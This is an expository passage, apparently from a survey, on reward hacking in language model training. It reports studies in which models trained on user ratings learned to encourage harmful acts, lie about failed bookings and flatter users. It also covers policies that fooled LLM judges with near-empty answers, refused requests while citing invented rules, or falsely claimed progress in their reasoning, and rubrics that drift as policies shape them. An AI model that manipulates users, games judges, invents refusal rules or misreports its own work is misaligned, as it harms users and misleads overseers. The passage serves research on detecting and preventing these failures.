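- The designers need a causal graph of the situation, and it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables.
- They have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it is a belief.
- Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the effect that the objective requires. Whether a reader clicks today may affect later reward both directly and by changing the reader's interests. The objective needs the click as it happened for one route and as it would have happened under the default action for the other. A simulation can supply both, but a real reader can't.
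- Somebody has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is an ethical decision.

### Training language models on user feedback

These examples are all simple simulations or thought experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual good and bad examples without needing comparisons between answers. After each round of training, they collected new conversations and trained the model again.

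| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | To say the booking succeeded |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To play down the risks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

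The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew worse as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior.

These environments reward different kinds of influence. In the politics environment, the model can earn a good rating by agreeing with what the user already thinks. In the booking environment, the model gives the user a false belief, and the user then rates the conversation based on that belief. This is reward-input tampering with a person in place of the test file. In the advice environment, the model gains by changing what the user does. The researchers set it up so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

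Assuming that every user in the therapy environment would reward encouragement is also unrealistic, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that the model could win their approval through harmful behavior. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage harmful behavior, while it gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average reward, so training favors learning to tell them apart even when one group is small.

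Mixing general safety data into the training did not help much, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests often failed to detect the harmful training anyway. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the model's scores were no different than before training.

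The researchers also had a judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and they tried training the model on the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking environment, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about success and instead talked users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, which the judge was worse at recognizing. In the therapy and politics environments, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed the filter.

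The models in these experiments are small and old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger judge might catch more. But Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to imperfect feedback, and they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable.

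In a later experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji, which users give to about 0.1 percent of messages. They then trained 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on this prediction together with helpfulness and safety scores. In a live test with real users, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 percent and a larger one raised it by 28 percent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

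The models became more "bubbly", and some repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the models presumably learned that saying goodbye leads to hearts. This is reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the models changed anyone's preferences.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did. Even brief conversations with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted the model more, which could lead them to rate it more highly. According to the study, training on such feedback could make models even more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimized for users' well-being, links sycophancy to reports of users whose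 delusions grew while a chatbot kept affirming them.

### Which influence is wrong

A good teacher also changes the people who will rate the course. The path test can't distinguish teaching from manipulation, just as it can't distinguish cleaning a lens from taping a picture over it.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the numbers aren't always enough to decide whether a system should influence someone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised, she is energized and wants the nudges. Her scores and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case. Someone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone therefore can't get both results from a rule based only on the mathematical structure.

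One reply is that the model omits something relevant, such as whether the influence works through evidence or deception. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might settle the matter, but doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people. The right answer for Diana is also disputable, since she may have good reasons to want to be left alone.

Some researchers ask whether the agent intends its influence. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (*The Reasons that Agents Act*, 2024) prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. An agent trained on a path-specific objective has no such path through the delicate state, so any change it causes there is unintended. Carroll and colleagues consider this standard too weak, because unintended changes can also do harm. They say that an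 objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing.

That broader definition also covers education and therapy, where changing the person may be the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they prefer to remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences rather than give it an incentive to keep them fixed. However, removing a tutoring system's incentive to change its student would also remove its incentive to teach well.

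Another possible standard is how people want their preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one set of preferences to another, which their model doesn't do explicitly. But people can change their minds about this too. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both requests are about how the assistant should treat her changing wishes, so the designers still have to decide which one it should follow.

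## Judges that read the policy's own words, 2025 to 2026

In many training runs, a language model rates the policy's outputs instead of a person. Its parameters usually stay fixed, so the policy can't gradually change the judge's preferences the way a recommender can change a reader's. But the policy writes part of the text the judge reads, and that part can change how the judge interprets the rest.

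### One window for the work and its context

Developers give a language model judge the instructions, the question, the reference answer and the submitted answer in one prompt, which it reads as a single sequence of text. Headings mark where each part begins, but nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the submitted answer only as material to grade. The submitted answer can therefore affect how the judge grades, whereas a script that compares a program's output with stored values makes the comparison the same way whatever the output contains.

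The policy can affect how the judge uses the reference answer even when it can't edit that answer. This is reward hacking without input tampering, but it can have the same effect as editing the answer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges on scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large model they treated as the standard of quality, and then trained policies against those judges. When the judges gave a score immediately, training produced ordinary reward hacking, in which the reward rose while scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies also came to score very well with gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by declining requests, citing invented rules to justify declining, and assessing their own answers favorably.

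The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. An 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the large model's prompt, because policies in trial runs had learned to write answers aimed at the judge.

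### A training run that collapsed

A policy can also win a judge's approval with almost no text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge to compare each response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of the trained policy's responses were the same short heading introducing some reasoning, with no reasoning after it. Nearly all the others were similar openings. The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses correct, even though it had the reference answers.

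The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten near-empty responses such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The researchers also measured how well most of the judges agreed with human graders on ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

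| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any response and question set | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Retrained judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
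| Retrained judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people about as well as the retrained judges did, yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers evidently doesn't reveal this weakness. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the medium-sized judges (7 and 14 billion parameters) agreed well with people and had fairly low false-positive rates, but those rates rose again in the largest models.

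Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of the submitted one. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on high-school mathematics. The response and reference answer were unchanged, so the question must have affected how the judge compared them. Removing the question helped much less on a set of open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Judges also often need the question to tell whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

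Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not work reliably. This lowered the average rate from 67 to 51 percent for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13 to 40 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained two judges on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judges had learned to reject more than the specific phrases they were trained on. But the low rates in the table cover only a fixed set of responses, and a policy in training can find others.

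A judge can become easier to exploit as its measured accuracy improves. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and a small judge that reviewed the answers the checker had rejected. Fine-tuning the judge raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49 to 62 percent and made the answers it accepted more likely to be correct. But after about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned judge, the policy began to exploit it by answering with single symbols and long strings of gibberish, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. A policy trained with the original judge did not do this, although that judge also accepted many such answers when the researchers tested it directly.

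A third judge, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed reliable throughout training. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer can influence the reasoning other judges write before they decide.

### Exposure

Testing a judge shows which bad answers it accepts, but not which ones a policy will learn to give. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict this before training. An update can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such successes per training step the pattern's exposure:

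exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Since N is the same for every pattern, only p × FPR affects how the patterns rank.

Suppose that each training step has 256 responses, as in the experiments, and that the judge has two weaknesses:

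| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2% | 0.5% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 60% | 90% |
| Uses per step | 5.12 | 1.28 |
| Exposure (rewarded uses per step) | 3.07 | 1.15 |

An audit of the judge alone would rank B as the more serious flaw. But A collects rewards more than twice as fast, so the policy should learn A first. In the experiments, a pattern typically took over after several hundred rewarded uses, and a curve fitted to the results puts the start of exploitation at about step

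281 / exposure^1.03

This gives step 89 for A and step 244 for B. By step 244, A would probably have displaced most other responses.

To test the account, Lyu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On its own, the model produced only 19 responses out of 174,760 that matched any of the 14 kinds of pattern they studied, so they seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples. About a quarter of these were pattern responses, and the rest were the policy's own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. A pattern could therefore be common in one version and rare in another while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

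They ran 36 main training runs of 300 GRPO steps each, using seven judges. They paired four judges with both hard and easy problems in 24 runs, and used the other three judges in nine runs to test whether the predictions would carry over. The remaining three runs used a policy without seeded patterns. The judge supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct but did not affect training. They counted exploitation as having begun when the share of test responses that used a pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

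Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12 and the highest false-positive rate in only six. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate.

The researchers then recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. Six used policies seeded with only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. The other four repeated earlier runs with a rule that blocked one pattern.

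| Predictor of the first exploited pattern | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 two-pattern runs | 4 runs with a blocked pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In four of the two-pattern runs, the winning pattern had a lower false-positive rate than the other, as in the example above. Blocking a previously winning pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because the policy found a different pattern. Fixing a judge's flaws one at a time may therefore do little to prevent exploitation.

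The false-positive rate alone predicts whether a policy will ever exploit a pattern almost as well as exposure does. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94 percent of the time. Exposure helps most in predicting which of several serious flaws a policy will exploit first.

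It also helps explain why the more accurate judge was exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on the same starting policies. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 percent of problems, while the original accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original in one run, the only run with that judge in which a pattern's exposure was high enough.

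### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on problems that it solved five to seven times.

The reason lies in how GRPO weights rewards. The version used here divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response receives an advantage, the weight of its push on the policy, of

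√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one response in a group, that response gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On hard problems, an accepted exploit is often one of the few successes in its group, so the update strongly reinforces it. Early in training, accepted responses to hard problems received about 2.6 times the advantage of accepted responses to easy ones.

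Rejections also make the policy less likely to use a pattern, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. A pattern accepted 60 percent of the time would spread on hard problems, where the judges accepted about 20 percent of all responses. On easy problems, where they accepted about 65 percent, it would do slightly worse than average, so training would discourage it even though it often earns a reward. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, but the judges accepted the patterns equally often on both.

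The same comparison explains why the first pattern to dominate doesn't always last. Once it appears in most responses, the group's average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can displace it. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the second had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In one of the two-pattern runs, the pattern with the higher rate had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so the first pattern remained dominant.

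By this reasoning, a very low false-positive rate gives good protection. In its worst result, the retrained 7B judge accepted a pattern 2.9 percent of the time. At that rate, the policy would have to use the pattern in about a quarter of its responses to reach an exposure of 1.92, the lowest at which exploitation occurred in the main runs. Even then, the pattern could gain only on problems where the judge accepted fewer than 2.9 percent of other responses.

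Some recent judges come close to this without special training. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one of the 14 test strings as a correct answer on 1.5 percent of problems, another on 0.4 percent, and the other 12 on none. But Qwen3.6-35B, also released in 2026, accepted a single symbol as the correct answer on 84.7 percent of problems.

The evidence for the exposure account comes from one small policy with seeded patterns, and the three runs without seeding showed no exploitation. Zhao and colleagues reported a collapsed run in which nothing had been seeded, but many ordinary solutions begin by announcing the reasoning to come, so their policy presumably only had to stop early. An exposure audit also covers only the patterns someone thought to test, which probably would not have included the invented rules that Liu and colleagues found.

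### Agents that describe their own work

When the policy is an agent, a judge may have to assess a long series of actions as well as a final answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, limits the judge's role. Its verifier compares every state-changing action with a list of required actions. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, while a judge decides whether free text, such as the body of a message, matches the reference.

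The researchers also used the verifier as a training reward, and the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only action in these tasks that changes anything is sending the user the answer, so success depended heavily on how the judge read one message. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complicated code-like text that gave no answer, and the judge accepted them. *ARE* (2025), the earlier report on the platform behind the benchmark, had already described the problem. Adding a general check of the message's style stopped the exploit.

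In a test on 450 action sequences labeled by people, 99 percent of the sequences the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for a judge that received all the criteria in one prompt. The sequences came from running various models on the benchmark, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the verifier remains when an agent trains against it.

Judges often read an agent's stated reasoning too, partly because it helps them understand the actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether this reasoning alone can mislead them. The researchers took 800 records of agents using websites and had another model rewrite the reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one case, an agent looking for a hotel package selected March 31 instead of March 30. The original reasoning said it needed to select March 30, and the judge noticed the mistake. The rewritten reasoning said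 the agent had selected the correct date, and the judge accepted this even though the record still showed the click on March 31.

False claims of progress raised the false-positive rates of two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more confident usually added 5 to 10 points. Some judges were less affected by false claims, which added 7.5 points for o4-mini. When GPT-4o read text descriptions of the screenshots, the effect of false claims was smaller but still large, so poor image recognition can't fully explain it.

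No agent learned this behavior in the experiment, because a model wrote the misleading versions on request. But the results show that an agent trained against such a judge could raise its reward by changing its account of what it did. The agent's reasoning would then serve much like a log it writes about itself, although the judge also has independent evidence. By the exposure argument, the risk would depend on how often the agent already overstates its progress.

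When the judge was warned not to trust the reasoning, the increase fell from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. But such defenses also made judges reject more successful work. When the reasoning was removed altogether, the share of real successes that judges recognized fell by as much as 13 points.

Giving the judge better evidence may avoid some of this trade-off. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared agents trained with rewards from three sources: a judge that read only the record of the agent's actions, a program that checked the outcome, and a judge that read both the record and a program's report of what had changed in the environment. The judge with the report produced the best agents at all three model sizes. Neither of the other two was consistently better.

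Other developers assume that agents will mislead the judge and try to limit how much reward they can gain by doing so. In Wang, Friedland and colleagues' *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a coding agent earns +1 or −1 for the final result, plus a smaller reward or penalty, partly determined by a judge, for each stage of the work. The researchers expected agents to fake effort, for example by running the same test repeatedly to look persistent. So they gave the stage rewards at most half the weight of the result and added automatic checks that can only subtract reward, so that the agent gains nothing by gaming them. The cap works less well when every attempt in a group fails, because the final result is then the same for all of them and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain, including those that come from the judge.

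## Rubrics that the policy can satisfy, reshape or write, 2025 to 2026

The weighted sum that turns a rubric into a reward can count faults as well as merits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common form of the reward. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. Then

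R = [Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ_k |w_k|

The reward lies between 0 and 1, and an answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. Suppose that someone asks how to treat a mild sunburn, and that the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the skin | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | No | Yes |
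| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Answer B gets a higher reward even though it contains a false claim, because the rubric gives more weight to a sentence about doctors than to avoiding the error. If the false claim had a weight of −5, answer A would get 0.77 and answer B 0.62.

Some developers fix the rubric before training. Others revise it after reading the policy's answers, or train the policy to write it.

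### High scores on a fixed rubric

A policy that can't change the rubric can still exploit the judge's mistakes in applying it and whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers but did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

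With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. The weaker judge also limited how much the policy improved. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until training ended.

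The researchers classified 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35 percent, the judge credited the answer with something it had not stated. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

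A better judge did not solve the second problem. The researchers had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The same three models judged both ways, which suggests that the rubric caused the reversal.

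Most of the criteria check only whether the answer contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. In a sample of 500 rubrics, these presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true, or whether the answer avoids something, carried 8.6 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble.

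After training, the policy satisfied 42.5 percent of the presence criteria, up from 27.6 percent, while its share for the other group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This fits the sunburn example, in which adding a sentence can raise the score by more than an error lowers it. But the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the policy with different weights. They also trained each configuration only once, and the panel's preferences may differ from those of human experts.

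### Criteria drawn from the policy's answers

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer to a question satisfies every criterion, all the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. Developers therefore look for new criteria in the policy's latest answers. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, DR Tulu, in which GPT-4.1 reads the current answers and the existing criteria and proposes new ones.

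In one of the paper's examples, the question was about storing insulin, and the original criteria covered general storage conditions. Some of the policy's answers were more detailed than others, and the rubric writer turned these differences into new criteria about how long particular formulations last and how to handle particular devices. The system can keep such criteria for the next time it trains on the question, so a detail that only some answers include can later become a requirement for all of them.

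Whether this is credited influence or drift depends on when the new criteria first count. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) keeps the rubric fixed during each stage of training and revises it between stages, so the policy's answers affect it only through drift. Fan and Yoon warn that revisions could move the rubric toward what the policy already does, so they require each revision to preserve the initial rubric's meaning and to improve agreement with a separate set of reference judgments. They also give more weight to kinds of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but never enough for an optional criterion to outweigh an essential one.

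Other systems score answers against new criteria written from those same answers. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a rubric writer reads a set of answers to one prompt and produces yes-or-no criteria meant to distinguish them. A judge then scores those answers against the criteria. Because the answers influence the criteria used to score them, the path D → Y → C → R from the earlier diagram of a judge remains open. Tencent uses a model trained this way to answer queries in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day.

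Suppose eight answers tie at 6 of 10 points, and one of them includes a warning nobody asked for. If the rubric writer adds a 2-point criterion for the warning, that answer scores 8/12, or 0.67, and the others score 6/12, or 0.50. GRPO then reinforces the warning, whether it is useful or padding.

Comparing answers within the group limits what the policy can gain, because a new criterion that all eight answers satisfy would earn none of them credit, as with an edit to a shared test file. Training can therefore reward an answer when its distinctive features become criteria, but not when the rubric becomes easier for every answer. Guan and colleagues limit this influence further by capping the criteria written from the current answers at a quarter of the maximum score. The rest comes from earlier criteria and a fixed base rubric. None of the papers cited here tests whether policies learn to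 include features so that the rubric writer will turn them into criteria.

### Training the rubric writer

Several systems also train the model that writes the rubric, which is often the same model that produces the answers. They reward it for rubrics that distinguish between answers, so a rubric that gives every answer full marks earns little or no reward. If the reward were the policy's score instead, the model would do best by writing a rubric that every answer passes.

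Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train one 8-billion-parameter model in both roles, alternating between 50 steps of answering and 50 steps of writing rubrics. A smaller judge with fixed parameters does the scoring. The writer's reward is

0.7 [J(a⁺) − J(a⁻)] + 0.3 F

where J(a) is the judge's score for answer a under the new rubric, and F is 1 if the rubric has a valid format. One way they choose the pair is to take a current answer as a⁺ and an answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier as a⁻, on the assumption that the later answer is better. A rubric that both answers pass earns only the 0.3 for format. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.65.

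This reward could reinforce a bad habit. If training has made the policy's answers longer, a criterion that favors length will distinguish later answers from earlier ones just as well as a criterion about quality would. The writer would earn reward for adding the length criterion, and the policy would then earn reward for making its answers even longer.

Li and colleagues do not report such a cycle. They found that the rubrics became more specific and the policy averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 percent for a policy trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1. In mathematics, the rubric writer sometimes put 80 percent of the weight on a criterion that contained the expected answer, so the model was graded mostly against its own answer key.

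Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, introduce a system called RACE. It trains the writer on cases where the answers varied but the rubric barely distinguished them. Let m_old be the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers under the old rubric, and m the gap between the same two under the new one. The writer's reward is

m / max(|m_old|, 0.05)

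limited to the range from −1 to 1. An easy rubric has m = 0 and earns nothing. But the old rubric decides which answer counts as better. If it put the worse answer ahead by 0.02, a new rubric that correctly puts the other ahead by 0.04 earns −0.8.

DynamicRubric shows why the writer needs some such guide to which answer is better. If v_k is the share of answers that pass criterion k, the writer's reward for separation is

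Σ_k w_k v_k (1 − v_k) / Σ_k w_k

A criterion contributes nothing to the reward if all answers pass it, and contributes the most if half of them do. But swapping every pass and fail leaves the reward unchanged, so a criterion that only the worst half of the answers meet earns as much as one that only the best half meet. To correct this, the system also uses the rubric to score answers that a dataset has already ranked, and rewards the rubric's writer when the scores reproduce that ranking.

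Guan and colleagues reward the rubric writer for criteria that separate the current answers, for agreement between its rubric and others written for the same answers, and for the share of its criteria that a frozen copy of the initial model judges valid. An easy rubric earns nothing for separation or agreement, though it might still earn the validity reward. They acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

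Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, a different system despite the similar name, give equal weight to four rewards for the writer:

- how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how varied its criteria are
- how similar it is to a rubric prepared in advance
- how much it helps the policy revise its answers, as measured by the prepared rubric

| System | How it decides which answers should score higher |
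|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Assumes, for some pairs, that later answers are better |
| Chen and colleagues | Uses the old rubric's ranking |
| Guan and colleagues | Compares several rubrics and rejects invalid criteria |
| Ding and colleagues | Uses a rubric prepared in advance |
| *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* | Uses a dataset of ranked answers |

In all five systems, the judge that applies the rubric stays fixed, and the writer isn't rewarded for the policy's later scores. Sharing parameters therefore doesn't by itself reward the model for writing easy rubrics, though training in one role can change how the model performs in the other. Li and colleagues got the same policy average when they used two separate models. Guan and colleagues trained only the answering role while the shared model kept writing rubrics. The policy's HealthBench score fell from 45.1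 to 41.6, which suggests that the writer needs its own training.

None of the papers cited here shows a policy deliberately softening its rubric. This is only weak evidence that policies wouldn't, because none of these systems rewards softening. A rubric can also become too easy without anyone intending it, which is drift. Chen and colleagues trained a model with the fixed 50-step alternation for 1,000 steps. Through step 800, all the answers received the same reward on 27 to 32 percent of prompts, and by step 1,000 this had risen to 44 percent. In RACE, which trains the writer when such ties persist, the overall rate was 24.5 percent, mostly because the policy had outgrown the criteria and all its answers scored high.

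### Removing an anchor

Fixed criteria, validity checks and human or prepared rankings anchor the rubric to a standard that neither the policy nor the rubric writer sets. To test what happens without an anchor, Ding and colleagues removed the reward for resembling the prepared rubric and used the new rubric itself to measure whether revised answers had improved.

The second change gives the writer a reason to make arbitrary demands. If a rubric requires every paragraph to begin with a number, for example, ordinary answers fail. The policy then reads the rubric, adds the numbers and passes, so the writer earns reward for a higher score even though the answers are no more useful.

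The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and tested it on harder HealthBench questions, another medical benchmark and two general ones. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and the FollowBench figure is the percentage of instructions for which the model met every constraint.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
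| Fixed, prepared rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Trained writer with anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
| Trained writer without anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

Removing the anchor lowered the HealthBench score by only 2.6 points, but it left the policy worse than the original model on the other three benchmarks. A developer who tested only on HealthBench would have missed most of the damage. The rubric writer's emphasis also shifted. Using its rubrics, the researchers correctly picked the better of two answers on 54 percent of safety questions, up from 35 percent with the anchor, but on only 45 percent of instruction-following questions, down from 60 percent. Ding and colleagues attribute this shift to the safety content of the medical training data. They ran each experiment once.

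When Guan and colleagues removed the validity check, annotators with experience of medical rubrics judged 39 percent of the criteria invalid, up from 5 percent with it. The share of criteria that conflicted with the facts rose from 2.5 to 15.6 percent. The policy's HealthBench score fell by only 2 points, but its score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the original model's 49.3.

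Removing the ranked answers from DynamicRubric did less harm, lowering the rubrics' average accuracy in choosing or ranking answers from 58.1 to 56.9 percent. Removing the reward for separation lowered it to 52.7 percent. The rubric writer presumably started with a fair idea of what makes an answer good, so separating answers usually meant finding real differences. This test measured the rubrics' accuracy, not the quality of a policy trained on them.

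When Li and colleagues removed the format reward, the share of valid rubrics fell from more than 85 percent to 23 percent, and the policy's average fell from 69.3 to 66.9 percent. They also varied the size of the judge, but they did not train the judge along with the policy in any of these ablations, so it is unknown how much protection the fixed judge provides.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

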